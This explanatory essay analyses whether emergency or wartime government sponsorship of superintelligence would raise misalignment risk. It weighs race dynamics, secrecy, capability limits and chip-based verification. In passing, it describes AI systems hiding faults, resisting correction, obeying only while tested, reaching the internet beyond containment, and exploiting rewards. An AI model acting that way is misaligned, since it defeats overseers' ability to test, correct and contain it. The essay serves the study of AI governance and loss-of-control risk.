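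Ukraine's use of drones that pick targets is a clear case of a government accepting less evidence before using a new technology because people would die while it waited. The choice is probably reasonable, because a drone that picks the wrong target may kill several people but not millions, and its makers can correct the software before the next attack. Accepting less evidence would be much more dangerous with an AI system that could hide its faults or resist correction. Ukraine has not had to decide whether to use such a system, so its use of drones is not evidence of how large a risk of losing control it would accept.

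## Whether emergency sponsorship would raise misalignment risk

No government facing defeat has yet funded an AI system more capable than people, so nobody can measure how emergency sponsorship would change the risk of misalignment. There are serious arguments that it would raise the risk and that it might lower it. An American proposal from 2024 is the closest thing to a plan for such a project.

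### The 2024 proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* begins its 32 recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The report describes AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover" and the commission had largely left the form of the contracts to the executive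 branch.

The recommendation does not mention misalignment, safety tests or any condition for stopping. Congress could add these, since the commission only gives advice. But the commission proposed wartime methods for a country at peace, and it gave the programme the purpose of winning a race.

### The case that the risk would rise

Supporters of a race often argue that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing more dangerous.

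They reason that a superintelligence able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's, so losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. It would also have to improve very quickly, because rivals could match or sabotage slow progress. Such rapid improvement, perhaps achieved by AI systems designing their successors, would leave little time to develop new control methods, and the old ones might fail on a much more capable system. A race also encourages governments to shift resources from control research to making the system more capable.

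Only the shift of resources is clearly an effect of racing. If AI is going to improve suddenly, it could do so at a company too, although government money might make that happen sooner. Katzke and Futerman's argument is a serious problem for people who expect a decisive victory, because they must also expect a very dangerous AI. But it does not show that the same AI would be more dangerous under a government.

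Deadlines are a more direct reason to expect more risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, and that a race would leave less time for alignment work. Safety tests take time, and so does fixing any faults they find. A manager with a fixed deadline therefore has a reason to test less, or to test too late for anyone to act on the results.

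A race would also make it harder for the United States and China to share safety research. They may still share some, because neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method that makes an AI system follow its owner's instructions could also make the system a better weapon, so a government at war might keep the method secret.

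Secrecy would also affect reviewers. People who check a classified project need security clearances, which the sponsor can withdraw. An AI project that excluded outsiders would have the same weakness as Los Alamos, where only project members assessed the danger of atmospheric ignition.

Finally, a government might accept more risk because losing to a rival seems as bad as a catastrophe, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad would build superintelligence because doing so carries the lower risk.

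Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that the American project would prevent the Chinese one. The table shows the two outcomes separately.

| American choice | Chance of losing control of superintelligence | Chance of Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2% | 18% |
| Go ahead | 10% | 0% |

The government believes it has halved the danger it faces, but it has made loss of control five times as likely. If alarming intelligence raised its estimate of China's chance of success from 20% to 60%, the government would accept up to a 60% chance of losing control, even though the technology had not changed.

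Leaders have accepted risks of this size before. President John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

### The case that the risk would fall

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely, partly for safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work when the danger was greatest.

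Suppose three American companies are within two months of each other and the nearest Chinese developer is a year behind. A company that stops for three months to repair a fault falls behind an American competitor. If the government merged the three, the joint project could stop for almost a year before China caught up. Its researchers could also learn from each other's failures, which competing companies have reasons to hide.

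This is the best argument for a government project, but it depends on the government choosing to slow down and use its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American administration would, since it has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not slow down after learning that Germany had no bomb, and the continuing war with Japan gave them a reason not to. An AI project in a wartime emergency would have a similar reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger for a government project in peacetime than for one in a war.

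A large lead might also be hard to keep. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who expected to lose would have reason to steal the system or attack the project before it was complete. The rival would feel safe only in a close race, and a close race would leave no time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, and note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

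A government could probably protect a system from thieves better than a company could, though not perfectly, since Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Isolation from outside networks would also help contain a misaligned system. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 could not have done so from a computer with no outside connection. Katzke and Futerman warn that such strict security could discourage the best researchers from joining. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack could do more damage.

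Military sponsors have their own reason to reject an AI system they cannot command, since an officer who sees it ignore orders in an exercise is unlikely to want it in battle. This is a safeguard against visible faults, though the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum put speed ahead of alignment. The safeguard does little against a system that obeys only while people are testing it.

Complete obedience would create a different danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence should sometimes refuse its operators, as soldiers should refuse illegal orders, because otherwise the few people who controlled it could seize power at home. A military sponsor might want to train it not to refuse.

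Government money can also pay for caution, as it did for DuPont's extra fuel channels at Hanford. But that caution came from DuPont, the contractor. A sponsor that wanted the same benefit would have to choose cautious developers and let them spend time as well as money on precautions.

### How strict peacetime is

How much an emergency would raise misalignment risk depends on how much more risk a government would accept than companies already do. Peacetime standards for AI are not very strict. Anthropic continues to develop more capable models even though its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

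AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* quotes the founders' 2023 warning about "the possibility of existential risk". But in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they thought stopping superintelligence would also be risky and difficult, because the benefits were huge, the cost was falling every year, and more and more organisations were building it. They thought stopping these organisations would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

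If others will build superintelligence anyway, one company's restraint seems to achieve little. This resembles the argument for an arms race, although nobody was at war. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI again warned that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic. OpenAI recommended shared safety standards and public oversight while still working towards such systems.

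Concern about AI extends beyond these companies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

If an emergency project carried a 12% risk of catastrophe and companies would otherwise have run a 10% risk, the project would add 2 percentage points. It would add the full 12 only if nobody would otherwise have built a dangerous system.

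Peacetime offers some protections that do not depend on strict rules. OpenAI could pause its own work in 2026 without military approval. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and warn the public, and outside researchers could find faults in publicly available models. A secret wartime project might lose all of these protections even if its written safety rules stayed the same.

### Riskier systems but fewer projects

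An emergency could make each AI system more dangerous and still reduce the total risk. Suppose five companies each build two very capable systems a year for three years, which makes 30 systems. If each system has an independent 1% chance of permanently escaping human control, the total risk that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

Now suppose a government merges the companies and cuts back on testing. The merged project builds only six systems in three years, but each has a 3% chance of escaping.

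| Case | Systems | Risk per system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 30 | 1% | 26% |
| One government project | 6 | 3% | 17% |
| One government project, building twice as fast | 12 | 3% | 31% |
| Two rival government projects | 12 | 3% | 31% |

The merger lowers the total risk even though each system is three times as dangerous. The project could accept a risk of up to about 4.9% per system before its total risk exceeded the five companies'. But the advantage disappears if the government uses its larger budget to build twice as fast, or if the project provokes a foreign rival to start its own.

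The result also depends on why systems escape. If each failure is a separate accident, building fewer systems leaves fewer chances for one. But companies often use similar training methods, so one misunderstanding about alignment could affect them all. In the extreme case, either every system has the fatal fault or none does. The total risk is then 1% for the companies and 3% for the government project, however many systems they build, so the merger triples the risk.

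A merger would also bring no benefit unless the government closed the competing projects. The 2024 proposal did not call for this. It would have paid several companies and publicly committed the United States to a race, which might have encouraged China to join. A project like that would probably raise misalignment risk. One that replaced its competitors, kept its schedule flexible and did not alarm its rivals might lower the risk, but a government facing defeat would find all three difficult.

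### Which limits could survive a war

Some limits would be easier than others for a frightened government to remove. The table shows who could override each kind.

| Limit | Who could override it in a war |
|---|---|
| Department rule or executive order | The officials who made it, their successors or anyone with power to waive it |
| Law | The legislature, or the president if the law has an emergency exception |
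| Risk threshold agreed in advance | Any government that ignores it, unless it is part of a law |
| Refusal by staff or a contractor | A government that can replace or compel them |
| Capability limits agreed by AI companies | Any company that withdraws, or a government that orders it to |
| Agreement between rival countries | Either country, by withdrawing or cheating |
| Limits built into chips under joint control | No country by a simple order, though one could try to break the hardware |

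Rules made by officials are the weakest. The Pentagon already has a board for waiving its own rules, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Harvard students in a 2026 debate, recounted in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, similarly argued that the current strategy needed laws and money from Congress to survive a change of administration.

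A safety law is harder to remove, but a later Congress could repeal it, and Congress can act quickly in a war, as it did with the First War Powers Act after Pearl Harbor. Repeal would still require a vote, which would take at least some days and give opponents a chance to speak. An emergency exception that the president could use alone would remove that advantage.

Kent proposed that risk limits for colliders be agreed in advance. This would replace a system in which managers chose which physicists to consult, and those physicists used their own ideas of acceptable risk. One group withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the danger after Kent criticised them, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation based on the corrected paper. An agreement on AI should therefore also specify who must reconsider a project when its safety argument changes.

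Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a single number, and nobody could reliably check one for AI. A list of required evidence, like the FDA's two-month rule for vaccines, would be more practical. A war cabinet could ignore the list, but only knowingly, and investigators could later prove that it had.

### People who can refuse

Some of the Harvard students objected to letting AI companies limit how the military uses their products. They pointed out that the makers of rifles and artillery have no veto over how their weapons are used, and argued that commanders and their lawyers should apply the laws of war. Others agreed that companies should not write those laws into their models, but wanted the military to write them in through its purchasing requirements or direct control.

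This is a good argument about who should choose targets, but it applies less well to misalignment. Unlike a rifle, an AI system may have aims of its own, and its developer may know about a fault that no commander can see. A contract could let the developer stop deployment of a system that failed agreed safety tests without giving the developer a say in military operations.

Whether a refusal works depends mostly on how easily the government can replace the person or company. Los Alamos carried on without Joseph Rotblat, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a competitor, but the German admirals of 1918 could not replace a fleet of mutinous sailors. AI researchers acting together might have similar power now, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A government needs to persuade fewer people as these agents do more of the work.

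### Limits on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would need safeguards before each increase in AI capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

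In 2023, Altman and Brockman argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they later wrote they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. They also argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

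Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, the *loss*:

loss = ln(perplexity).

A perplexity of 8 gives a loss of about 2.1, and a perplexity of 4 gives about 1.4. Lower values mean better predictions, so under a limit, a company could not go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

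The main problem is that developers measure loss after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as programming and solving scientific problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks the measure is easy to game and expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

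Relying more on reinforcement learning could make misalignment more likely, because capable systems often find unintended ways to earn their rewards. A company that did so to stay within its perplexity limit might therefore build a less capable system that was harder to trust.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress such a limit would allow. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, an advance that now takes a year would take nearly two under the limit. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

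The proposal would be easy to override in a war. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government could tell a company to cross the limit and keep the result secret. Even in peacetime, Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's figures because they would help competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In a war the same figures could help an enemy, and if governments classified them, companies could no longer check that their rivals were keeping to the limit.

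### Limits that rivals share

Katzke and Futerman think countries could agree not to build superintelligence, because each would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustrative game, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 1/9, so a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

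A war could change this. If being the only country to hold back meant a terrible defeat, worth −20 instead of 0, the government would need to be more than 72% confident that its rival will hold back too, just when the two countries trust each other least. The points are invented, but they show why an agreement that looks stable in peacetime might fail in an emergency.

Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that detection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power.

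Aarne and Petrie propose building the limits into AI chips so that rivals would not have to rely on inspections alone. A security processor on each chip could report how people used the chip and block forbidden uses. If two groups of countries did not trust each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed. A president could not remove such a limit simply by signing an order.

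The chips would still need protection from tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If they had tampered with only ten, the chance would be about 1%, and a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a powerful model.

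In a war, a government could seize the data centres on its own territory and try to break the chips' protection, or use older chips it had hidden. Either would take longer than waiving a rule. But rivals would have to agree on the design, oversee the factories and install the chips before the war began.
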